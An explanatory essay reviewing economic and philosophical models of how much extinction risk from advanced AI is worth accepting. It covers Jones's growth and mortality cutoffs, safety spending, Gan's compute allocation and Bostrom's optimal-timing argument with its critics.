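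A 40-year-old American might live another 40 years, so $10 million is $250,000 per year of life. Jones puts average consumption at about $40,000 a year, which makes a year of life worth roughly six years of consumption. He writes this ratio as v. In general, v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c), where u(c) is a person's utility, or wellbeing, from a year at consumption c (with death counted as zero), and u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar.

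If society runs the AI for one more year, consumption rises by the growth rate g, and everyone runs a risk δ of losing a future in which each year is worth v years of consumption. The extra year is worth it as long as δ × v is less than g, so society should stop when v reaches g/δ. Jones simplifies the problem by assuming that all the growth and risk arrive at once, after which the survivors keep their higher income forever. Population size and the discount rate then cancel out, because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

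With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, g/δ is 10. A year of life is worth six years of consumption today (v = 6), so another year of AI brings an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption and a gain of 10%, and society goes ahead. As people get richer, v rises, and society stops when it reaches 10. With a 2% risk, the expected loss is already 12%, and society should never start. At today's v, the expected loss equals the gain when the annual risk is about 1.7%.

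### How quickly extra income loses its value

How long society should run the AI depends on how fast v rises, which depends on diminishing utility. A second car, for example, usually adds less to someone's life than the first. Economists write the strength of this effect as γ, which Jones applies to income throughout his work. Doubling a person's income cuts the value of their next dollar to half if γ is 1 (the logarithmic case), a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

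With logarithmic utility, v(c) = 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's. v reaches 10 when ln c = 4, which means people are about 55 times richer than today. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of surviving 40 years at a 1% annual risk is 67%. With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today.

| γ for income | Years of AI at 1% annual risk | Consumption afterwards | Chance of extinction | Years of AI at 2% annual risk |
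|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% | 0 |

A 55-fold rise roughly matches the gap between the United States and the poorest countries today, and anyone who accepts logarithmic utility should take a one-in-three chance of extinction to get it. In slides for a later talk, Jones asks whether AI entrepreneurs are just not very risk averse. His reason for everyone else to be cautious is that people do not need a fourth flat-screen television and would rather have more years to enjoy what they own. Poorer people, who have more use for extra income, could reasonably accept more risk.

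The zeros in the last column are sensitive to the value of v. Jones's later work puts American consumption at $56,000 per person, which lowers v from 6 to about 4.5. At a 2% annual risk, society would then run the AI for about a year if γ is 2, and for about five years, with a 10% chance of extinction, if γ is 1 (logarithmic utility). The difference between the two cases remains large.

### A single gamble

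In Jones's second model, society decides once and for all whether to adopt AI. Adoption carries a one-time risk of killing everyone immediately. If people survive, consumption grows at 10% a year forever instead of 2%. Jones looks for the cutoff risk, at which adopting AI and doing without it are equally good. He also tries a version in which AI delivers infinite consumption at once, and versions in which it cuts the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

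| γ for income | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption adds so little in the lower two rows because utility has an upper limit whenever γ is above 1. With γ = 2, a year at today's average consumption is worth 6 units of utility and a year of infinite consumption is worth 7. The discounted total over future years is 325 units per person without AI, 342 with 10% growth and 350 with infinite consumption. Since 325 is about 95% of 342, a 4.9% risk of losing everything cancels the gain from growth.

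Longer lives raise the ceiling on total utility. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year on top of the 1% death rate, so a constant yearly benefit is worth 50 times its yearly value. Halving the death rate raises that multiple to about 67, and total utility rises to 458 with 10% growth. A person could lose 29% of that and be no worse off than without AI, so the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk is 29%. Almost all of the improvement comes from the extra years, since Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 26% when mortality is halved and growth stays at 2%.

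Jones explains this by saying that deaths from disease and deaths from AI are "in the same units". Someone who avoids a fatal cancer gains what extinction would take away, whereas each extra dollar of income adds less utility than the last. The individual cares about the total risk of dying. With a much lower discount rate, the cutoff for an AI that halves mortality can exceed 90%, a result that depends heavily on how much future people count.

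Evan Hubinger estimates at least a 10% chance of extinction. By these results, that risk is too high to accept for growth alone, even infinite growth, if γ is 2 or more, but it could be acceptable if AI also halved mortality. In this framework, anyone who accepts a double-digit risk must either think extra income loses little value as people get richer or expect AI to save many lives.

Jones assumes that AI would halve mortality. He reasons that an AI able to produce 10% growth would surely also cure diseases, which is plausible, but the size of the effect is a guess. If AI reduced mortality by a quarter instead, the cutoff with γ = 2 would be about 17%. The calculation also assumes that people can get the longer lives only by taking the risk. If safer, specialised medical AI could halve mortality by itself, the dangerous AI would add only growth, and the cutoff would fall back to about 4%.

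### How much to spend on making AI safer

Both models treat the risk as something society can only accept or refuse. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build the AI and asks how much it is worth paying to reduce the danger. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is more than 5% of GDP a year, although this would be worth paying only if it removed the whole risk.

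The Covid-19 pandemic offers a rough comparison. Its mortality risk was about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by cutting back on economic activity, to limit the deaths. Many experts put the risk from AI higher than 0.3%. Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that few people think 4% was exactly the right amount. Covid was also visibly killing people when governments acted, while the risk from AI is a forecast. The comparison shows that rich countries can make sacrifices of this size, but it is weak evidence that they should do so to reduce the risk from AI.

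Jones therefore builds a model that accounts for how effectively spending reduces the risk. A typical American divides income between consumption and AI safety for ten years, after which extinction either happens or does not. Without safety spending, the risk is 1%. Half of that risk is avoidable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part, lowering the total risk to 0.75%. The person is selfish and places no value on future generations.

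On these assumptions, Jones finds that the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time:

| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
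| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Since nobody knows the right values for these inputs, Jones also ran ten million simulations that drew them at random. He drew the initial risk uniformly from 0% to 2%, the share of it that could be avoided from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations, and it was zero in 33%, where the risk was tiny or money could do little about it. When Jones raised the maximum initial risk to 10%, the best amount was at least 1% of GDP in 87% of the simulations. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not the probability that a government ought to spend the money.

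This model also seems to understate the cost of the spending. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs a person 1.58 years' income. By Jones's own calculation, removing all of the avoidable risk would be worth only about 0.6 years' income, and this spending removes only two-thirds of that risk. A selfish person would be paying far more than the safety is worth to them. The mismatch appears to arise because the model compares the benefit of ten years' spending with the consumption lost in only one of those years.

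When all ten years are counted, the first dollar spent on safety buys about 42 cents' worth of survival, so the best amount to spend in the baseline case drops to zero. By a rough calculation, spending 1% of GDP a year would still be justified in fewer than one in five of the main simulations.

But if the initial risk is raised from 1% to more than about 2.4%, with the other baseline values unchanged, some spending becomes worthwhile. At 5%, the median answer to one question in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. A smaller risk could also justify spending if early safety work is unusually productive or if people care about their descendants.

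In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In his slides, he suggests that a more cautious figure of about $100 billion, a third of that, would be straightforward to justify. Whether either sum is right depends mainly on what the money would achieve, which nobody has measured.

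The same economist can consistently accept a 29% risk of extinction in one paper and spend a large share of national income to remove part of a 1% risk in another, because the papers address different questions. The 29% is the most that people should accept when their only alternative is to give up AI and the longer lives it brings. A patient might accept an operation with a 3% risk of death and still pay a great deal for a surgeon who could reduce it to 2%. Similarly, a planner with a 29% cutoff could go ahead at a 10% risk, but cutting that risk to 8% would be worth $200,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The high value of life explains both the low cutoffs for growth and the willingness to spend.

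### Small risks and extinction

The $10 million figure comes from decisions about small risks, but Jones applies it to a chance that everyone dies. At the same rate, someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would have to pay $1 million to avoid a 1 in 10 risk, and most people don't have $1 million. Many would also refuse to accept such a risk for any sum. Jones's utility function allows for changes in wealth, but it still extrapolates from modest risks and ordinary incomes to situations nobody has experienced.

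These decisions also concern a person's own death, or at most a few deaths. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse and that accounting for that view would lower the cutoffs.

The ceiling on utility may err in the other direction, making the cutoff too low. With γ = 2, infinite consumption makes a year only 17% better than an average American year today, and with γ = 3, only 8% better. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an extension of Jones's first paper, Tom Houlden reports an objection by the economist Philip Trammell. New medicines, foods and devices let a very rich person today live better than any amount of money would have allowed a thousand years ago, so the ceiling may rise as people invent things.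 If AI raised it from 7 to 8, and slower progress without AI did not, the cutoff for infinite consumption with γ = 2 would rise from 7.1% to about 19%. That is still well below the logarithmic result, but high enough to change the answer for someone who puts the risk at 10%.

Jones also assumes that a world without AI faces no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) drop that assumption. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) summarises their result that faster technological development can lower the total risk if standing still is dangerous too. If other causes, such as engineered pandemics, brought a 0.1% chance of extinction every year and AI would eliminate that risk, the cutoff for 10% growth in Jones's second model with γ = 2 would roughly double, from 4.9% to 9.6%. But if AI added to those dangers, for instance by making pandemics easier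 to engineer, the cutoff would fall.

### Who gets the growth and who decides

In Jones's models, everyone's income rises together. But Andrew Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, considers a case where a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, because the gains go to people who own private AI companies. The household's consumption falls by 25%. It would be worse off even with no extinction risk, so it should accept none unless AI also lengthened its members' lives.

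Chen proposes that governments transfer some of the gains to those who lose. Transfers usually waste some money, but an economy growing explosively could afford the waste. The paper also argues that households who cannot buy shares in private AI companies may rationally oppose AI that would benefit society as a whole. AI agents wrote most of the text from a specification by Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, who warns in a preface that the result about household opposition holds only if one leaves out extinction risk. The arithmetic of the falling household share does not depend on that assumption. Because of the falling share, a cutoff calculated from average income applies only if the people bearing the risk receive the average gain.

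Jones also has a single planner choose for everyone, though he knows that AI companies do not decide this way. In the interview with Gilson, he described their race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company has reasons to keep going although all would do better if they all slowed down. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. Once the market is large enough, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. A planner using Jones's cutoff would stop in such a case. A government or an international body can therefore use the cutoffs to decide what to allow, but they do not predict what competing companies will do.

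### When the risk can be reduced first

Jones's first paper leaves out safety work, and he notes that it may be best to delay AI until further safety work can no longer lower the risk. Houlden adds this possibility and ordinary economic growth without AI, which Jones's first model also omits.

Ordinary growth of 2% makes the gamble less attractive because AI adds 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10, and because extinction would destroy a richer future. With nearly logarithmic utility, a 1% annual risk and a 5% discount rate, the optimal length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2 or 3, society should no longer use it at all. The effect is much smaller if AI would bring 30% growth, because 2% is small by comparison.

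Houlden then considers a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, when AI would otherwise bring 30% growth. The pause increases welfare only if income loses its value slowly and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. The largest gain is 3.27% of the value of the future. In the other cases, the loss from delaying growth outweighs the added safety. Houlden also calculated the best length of pause if each year of waiting lowered the annual risk by 10% or 20%. In the original table, the best choice in most cases was not to pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported that the code had missed better solutions and that a pause was sometimes best where the table had shown none.

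These pauses reduce the risk only by assumption. Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) instead models how a company's computing power improves safety. The company divides that computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents the results as a scenario, not an estimate.

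In Gan's safest plan, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows the full-speed path to the final system, starting up to a year late. Computing power quadruples in a year, so the company can follow that path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, which leaves more for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. In the scenario, a company that does only safety research halves the danger every 2.9 months. But if research is less than about 57% as productive as that, no plan can both keep the monthly risk below the scenario's limit of roughly 1% and finish within a year of the full-speed date.

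Gan's paper on allocation considers a milder plan that takes the extra computing power from customers without delaying AI. Early safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Customers lose about two months' worth of the services they would have received during those 18 months.

These results don't change Jones's cutoffs, but they do change the risk to compare with them. The comparison is only approximate, because Gan's catastrophe is a permanent loss of control, which some people might survive. Risks of 75% and 51% are both far above every cutoff for γ = 2 or 3. An 8% risk is too high to accept for growth alone, even infinite growth, but well below the 27% to 30% cutoffs for an AI that also halves mortality.

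## Extinction risk weighed against deaths from ageing and disease

Jones's cutoffs rise steeply when AI saves lives as well as raising incomes, and he supposed only that it would halve mortality. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that it could almost eliminate death from ageing and disease. Much of Bostrom's earlier work argued that humanity should give very high priority to avoiding extinction, so the paper shocked some people who had learned that view from him. It considers only people alive today and asks whether superintelligence would give them longer and better lives. In outline, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

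1. About 170,000 people die every day. Without superintelligence, everyone now alive will die too, after 40 more years on average.
2. An aligned superintelligence could develop treatments that cut everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average.
3. If the launch goes wrong, everyone dies at once and loses the years they had left.
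4. A launch is good for people alive today if it raises the number of years they can expect to live, adjusted for the quality of those years.
5. Therefore a launch can be good for them even if it carries a high risk of killing them all.

The 40 years are the difference between global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30), rounded down. The 1,400 years are based on death rates in rich countries, where a healthy person in their early twenties has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year. Someone whose risk stayed at that level would live about 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). Bostrom calls this estimate conservative because a superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill young people.

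### Russian roulette or surgery

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies," since refusing to build AI doesn't save anyone from dying of old age. He objects for the same reason to critics such as Roman Yampolskiy who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Someone who plays with one bullet in six chambers can avoid the 17% risk of death by putting the gun down.

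Bostrom compares the choice to one facing a patient with advanced heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing daily risk of death. Surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death but, if it succeeds, gives the patient many more years in better health. A sensible patient compares the two prospects and doesn't reject the operation just because it is dangerous.

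The comparison is right about the baseline, but it makes the situation sound more urgent than it is for most people. Suppose the heart patient has six months left and would gain 20 years from a successful operation. If only expected years count, the patient should accept any risk of death below 1 − 0.5/20, or 97.5%. The answer is almost the same for a healthy 30-year-old who could risk 40 remaining years for 1,400, because the ratios of years gained to years risked are similar (40 to 1 and 35 to 1). But the patient risks six months, while the 30-year-old risks most of an ordinary life, and many people would take the first gamble and refuse the second. Surgeons can also quote a death rate from earlier operations, and they operate only on patients who agree.

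### The go/no-go rule

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. If the yearly risk of death stays constant at m, the average remaining lifespan is 1/m. Write m0 for the risk without superintelligence and m1 for the risk after a successful launch, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life in each case. Without a launch, people can expect q0/m0 quality-adjusted years. With a launch that has a probability x of killing everyone, they can expect (1 − x) × q1/m1. The launch gives them more if

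x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0).

| Years left without superintelligence | Years left after a successful launch | Quality of those later years | Cutoff risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,400 | Same as now | 97% |
| 40 | 60 | Same as now | 33% |
| 40 | 60 | Twice as good | 67% |

In the first case, a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people can already expect. In the second, superintelligence improves medicine but has little effect on ageing. In the third, 60 years at double quality count as 120, so people can accept a two-thirds risk and still expect the equivalent of 40.

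The paper's table for the first case is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", but Bostrom wrote in an online discussion of the paper that the model is not meant to show that a 97% risk is "acceptable", and that putting it that way could be highly misleading. The model shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97%, if the assumptions hold. It ignores how the gains are distributed and whether later years are worth as much as earlier ones.

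A footnote in the paper allows the simple model's probability of catastrophe to stand for the expected fraction of people who die. On that reading, the rule would also approve of killing 96% of humanity for certain so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years, since the average across everyone would be 56 years. Almost everyone would call that monstrous. Bostrom gives two good answers, though neither is part of the rule. He says that there may be reasons to treat deliberately killing people differently from allowing technology to advance, and that the outcome would be radically unequal.

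### What the later years are worth

The rule values every year equally, so 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people value years this way. He points out that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, even with $10,000 added to the prize.

He therefore also considers diminishing utility of lifespan, and again writes its strength as γ. This γ is unrelated to the one that Jones applies to income, and the two have very different typical values. If a lifespan of L years is worth L to the power (1 − γ), the cutoff for exchanging 40 years for 1,400 becomes

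1 − (40/1,400)^(1 − γ).

Bostrom uses a middle value of γ = 0.26 for lifespan, with low and high values of 0.15 and 0.35. He takes these from studies in which health economists estimated how people value longer and shorter lives. The cutoff falls only from 97% to 93% when γ is 0.26, but it falls to 30% when γ is 0.9.

Bostrom also allows for people who care less about years further in the future. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the 40 years are worth about 18 and the 1,400 years about 33, so the longer life is worth less than twice what people already have. The table applies the formula to both adjustments. Only the 97% cutoff is Bostrom's own figure.

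| γ for lifespan | Cutoff for doubling 40 years to 80 | Cutoff for 1,400 years | Cutoff for 1,400 years, discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 97% | 44% |
| 0.26 | 40% | 93% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 83% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 7% | 30% | 6% |

Readers can use the second column to check which γ for lifespan fits a particular person. Someone with γ = 0.26 would accept a 40% chance of dying today to double their remaining 40 years. That seems much too bold for most people, which suggests that γ should be higher when the stakes are this large. Going from 40 years to 1,400 takes about five doublings, so a person who would risk at most 10% for one doubling should risk at most about 42% for the whole gain, and a person who would risk only 1% should risk at most about 5%. People's answers about such risks are still guesses about a choice nobody has faced, and the health economists' estimates concern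 lifespans of ordinary length.

Discounting has a larger effect than Bostrom's middle value of γ, and the 44% cutoff may still be too high. His model gives everyone a constant 2.5% risk of death each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. Most people die late in life, so more of their remaining years come soon and lose less value through discounting. If everyone lived exactly 40 more years, the cutoff in the top row would be about 28% instead of 44%, and the true figure is probably between the two.

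Better lives after a launch raise the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk. The main version of Bostrom's later models uses 3% discounting, γ = 0.26 for lifespan, and a quality of life that doubles after a launch. It gives a cutoff of about 61% for a choice between launching now and never launching. Jones's cutoff of about 26%, for halved mortality and unchanged growth, is lower mainly because halving mortality is a far smaller gain than the 35-fold reduction Bostrom assumes.

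Some people think a life is more or less complete at about 70 and that further years add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. On this view, a 30-year-old who would reach 70 anyway gains nothing from a longer life, and should accept no risk unless superintelligence would improve the 40 years before then. If it doubled the quality of those years, the highest acceptable risk would be 50%.

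Bostrom thinks people who hold the full cup view confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that usually come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their time more than others assume, but little evidence about whether anyone wants another thousand years or what they would risk to get them.

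### Whether superintelligence would deliver long lives

The second premise is a forecast. Bostrom supports the claim that superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing by citing a 1999 book on nanomedicine, his own *Superintelligence* and a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei. The reasoning is that a system far better than people at biology could find treatments that people have missed. Even Häggström, who sharply attacks the paper in *Full speed ahead!*, agrees that the prospects for radical life extension "do look excellent" once an aligned superintelligence exists. The premise is plausible, but nobody can yet test how far intelligence alone would speed up medicine.

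Bostrom says that AI slightly short of superintelligence probably would not reduce mortality quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then spread around the world. Yet in his models, mortality drops as soon as a superintelligence launches successfully.

Trials of a treatment for ageing may be a smaller obstacle than making it and getting it to eight billion people, which could take much longer. Of 1,000 seventy-year-olds in a rich country, roughly 20 die each year. If the treatment lowered their risk of death to a 20-year-old's, fewer than one would. A trial could detect an effect that large within a year or two, although it would miss side effects that take decades to appear.

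Bostrom's formulas show how much these doubts matter. The cutoffs below, again not his own, assume that γ for lifespan is zero and that years after a launch are no better than years now.

| What happens after a successful launch | Cutoff, no discounting | Cutoff, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality falls immediately | 97% | 44% |
| Mortality falls after 20 years | 95% | 21% |
| Half a chance that it falls, otherwise no change | 94% | 28% |
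| One chance in ten that it falls, otherwise no change | 77% | 7% |

If we don't discount future years, doubts about whether medicine will radically extend life barely change the result, because a one-in-ten chance of 1,400 years is worth 140 years, still far more than 40. This reasoning is uncomfortably close to Pascal's Wager. With 3% discounting, the same doubts matter a great deal. Someone who gives radical life extension one chance in ten should then refuse the 10% risk of extinction that Evan Hubinger estimates.

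The third premise, that failure means immediate death for everyone, could be wrong in either direction. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everybody. People could then tolerate a higher probability of misalignment than of extinction, perhaps even 100% on his assumptions. But a superintelligence, or the people who controlled it, might keep others alive in terrible conditions. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the years after success would be good, the cutoff would fall from 97% to 49%, before any discounting. The go/no-go rule leaves out this possibility because it counts every failure as zero.

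### Safer ways to live longer

The first premise is that without superintelligence everyone now alive will die on roughly the present schedule. That would be false if ordinary medicine, or AI too specialised to threaten anyone, could also slow ageing. As with Jones's cutoffs, we should then count only the benefits that superintelligence adds beyond those alternatives.

If safer methods could raise the average remaining lifespan to 700 years, the highest acceptable extinction risk for a chance at 1,400 years would be 50%, without discounting future years. If they could provide the full 1,400, a longer life would be no reason to accept any risk. Smaller improvements matter mainly to people who discount the future. Doubling the remaining lifespan from 40 years to 80 lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to 94% without discounting, but from 44% to 28% with a 3% discount rate.

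Bostrom accepts the general point and says that effective treatments for ageing could justify a much later launch. People could decide to delay before the treatments arrived, as long as they could see them coming. In his example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They could then put off superintelligence for 50 years, with fewer deaths in that time than in 10 years at present rates. The first five years would count in full, and the other 45, at a tenth of the present rate, would count as 4.5.

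In the paper, Bostrom works through eight scenarios for progress in AI safety and tests what would happen if mortality fell before a launch, but he does not estimate how likely medicine is to achieve this without superintelligence. In the online discussion, he added that technical progress on longevity has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

The case for accepting a very high risk assumes that there is no safer way to get most of the benefit. This assumption seems to be the most important gap in the argument. Slow progress in the past is some evidence for it, but researchers then had much weaker AI to help them. There might also be no safer way if the only systems able to solve ageing are general enough to be dangerous.

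### Whether people would choose the gamble

Häggström agrees with Bostrom that one should weigh the benefits of AI as well as the dangers. But he objects that Bostrom's paper counts only people alive today, even though Bostrom's earlier work helped found the school of thought that gives great weight to people in the far future. The calculation also leaves out Häggström's own wishes for future generations.

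The result depends heavily on who is counted. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept higher risks. Bostrom's cutoffs for people alive today are many times higher than a few per cent.

Häggström's second objection is that the paper measures people's wellbeing and mostly ignores their preferences. A person may want their children to have happy lives, or humanity to continue, without expecting to enjoy either outcome. Bostrom argues that concern for other people who are already alive roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents. That may be right about families, but it does not cover the wish for humanity to survive.

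Häggström also thinks most people would reject the bargain outright. He expects that if they were asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would not name even 1% and would find the question absurd. He offers no survey to support this, though Bostrom's own remark about the coin flip also suggests it. One could reply that people are confused about what is good for them, but Häggström considers acting on that view extreme paternalism. He is also appalled that the paper never mentions consent.

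The 95% in Häggström's example fairly describes one result of Bostrom's model. With no discounting and no progress in safety, the best choice in the model at a 95% risk is to launch immediately. With 3% discounting, the best choice at that risk is never to launch. Häggström mentions that the results vary with the assumptions, but his criticism focuses on the most extreme case.

Häggström's last objection is about how people will use Bostrom's paper. Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown conclusions others draw from the paper. The objection has some merit. Right after disclaiming any policy, Bostrom offers a "possible practical upshot": to move quickly towards AGI and be ready to slow down shortly before putting it to full use.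 A hurried reader will probably remember that advice and forget the restriction.

Bostrom answered similar criticisms from other readers online. He would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct moral view, or the one he would endorse after considering everything. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it helps to work out separately what each part implies. He did the same in earlier papers for a view that counts all possible future people. On preferences, he compared the analysis to advice to a patient, who still makes the final decision. He also conceded that people may well quote the paper carelessly.

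These replies are a convincing defence of the paper as philosophy. They also limit what anyone can conclude from it, because a government that cared even moderately about future generations could not use the paper's cutoffs without adjusting them.

### The harm of delay to people alive today

Other readers welcomed the restriction that Häggström dislikes. One commenter praised Bostrom for pointing out that a pause in AI development would probably gravely harm billions of living people by delaying medical progress. The commenter appears to be Matthew Barnett, who defends the argument as his own in later replies. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) had already justified faster AI development by its benefits to people alive today, which he expects to include better medicine, much greater prosperity and a wider variety of products.

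In the exchange that followed, a critic objected that regulators who delay a cure do not harm anyone but merely fail to prevent the harm done by the disease. The reply was that a government that forcibly stops companies from developing treatments harms patients, just as someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head harms the patient on the table. The comparison works well for a ban on safe medical research, but less well for AI that might kill bystanders, because then the surgeon is also endangering everyone else in the hospital, and stopping the operation protects them.

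The number of people harmed by a pause depends on how long it lasts. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a pause would have to last more than 30 years to result in two billion deaths. On the same assumption, a pause of a year or two would still result in a death toll comparable to that of a world war.

Barnett does not rely on cutoffs like Bostrom's, but he writes that his case for acceleration "depends in large part on the risk being low". Even if the risk were higher, he would reject an argument for delay based on the number of possible future people. His position is therefore much easier to accept for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% than for someone who shares Hubinger's estimate. At a 10% chance of extinction, the expected deaths among people now alive equal more than 13 years of deaths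 from all causes at the present rate.

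## Whether to wait for safer systems, and who must prove what

About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, delaying it by a year saves lives on average only if the delay lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on how fast safety research can reduce the danger.

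The go/no-go rule leaves out the option of waiting, since it compares launching now only with never launching. In Bostrom's second model, people can launch later at a lower risk, but some of those now alive will have died by then.

### A formula for how long to wait

The number of years of waiting that gives people the longest expected lives, written t*, is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)].

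- p0 is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- m0 and m1 are, as in the go/no-go rule, the yearly risks of death without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and after a successful launch (1/1,400, or about 0.07%).
- r is the speed of safety progress. If safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r = −ln(1 − g), where ln is the natural logarithm.

If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. The table applies the formula to a starting risk of 50%. The waiting times are Bostrom's, and the other columns follow from the same assumptions.

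| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch | Share of people who die waiting | Expected years of life per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 0% | 700 |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 21% | 910 |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 9% | 1,230 |

The slowest progress gives the shortest wait because waiting then reduces the risk too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime. At a 50% risk, a 1% yearly improvement raises the chance of success by only half a percentage point in the first year. During that year 2.5% of people die, half of whom would have lived to benefit from an immediate launch, so waiting loses 1.25 points. At 10% a year, the first year of waiting gains five points and loses the same 1.25. Later years gain less because less risk remains, and once the risk has fallen to 19%, another year loses as much as it gains. At 50% a year, researchers remove most of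 the risk quickly, so the wait is short.

One reader of Bostrom's paper called it "absurd" to launch immediately at a 50% risk with 1% progress if a later superintelligence could probably revive people from preserved brains. In that case, people who died during the wait might not be lost. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing preservation methods work, but very few people use them.

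The formula also creates a bad incentive. A developer who neglected safety research would make slow progress, and could then cite the formula as a reason to launch at once. That would be a misuse, because the formula treats the speed of progress as fixed, although companies and governments can change it. In this model, raising safety progress from 1% to 10% a year adds about 210 expected years to each person's life, so the best response to slow safety research is to speed it up.

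The model's death rate of 2.5% is a more serious problem, because it is more than three times the real one. At the real rate, the first year of waiting in the 1% case would lose less than 0.4 points and gain 0.5. Waiting would then be better than launching immediately, at least until the people now alive grew older and their death rate rose.

When progress is slow, the answer also depends on how people value later years. The next table keeps the starting risk at 50% and adds Bostrom's adjustments one at a time, with the risk at launch in brackets.

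| Yearly fall in risk | No adjustments | 3% discounting | Also, life after launch is twice as good | Also, γ for lifespan is 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now (50%) | 29.1 years (37%) | Launch now (50%) | 4.4 years (48%) |
| 10% | 9.4 years (19%) | 11.3 years (15%) | 6.7 years (25%) | 8.4 years (21%) |
| 50% | 3.9 years (3%) | 3.9 years (3%) | 3.2 years (5%) | 3.6 years (4%) |

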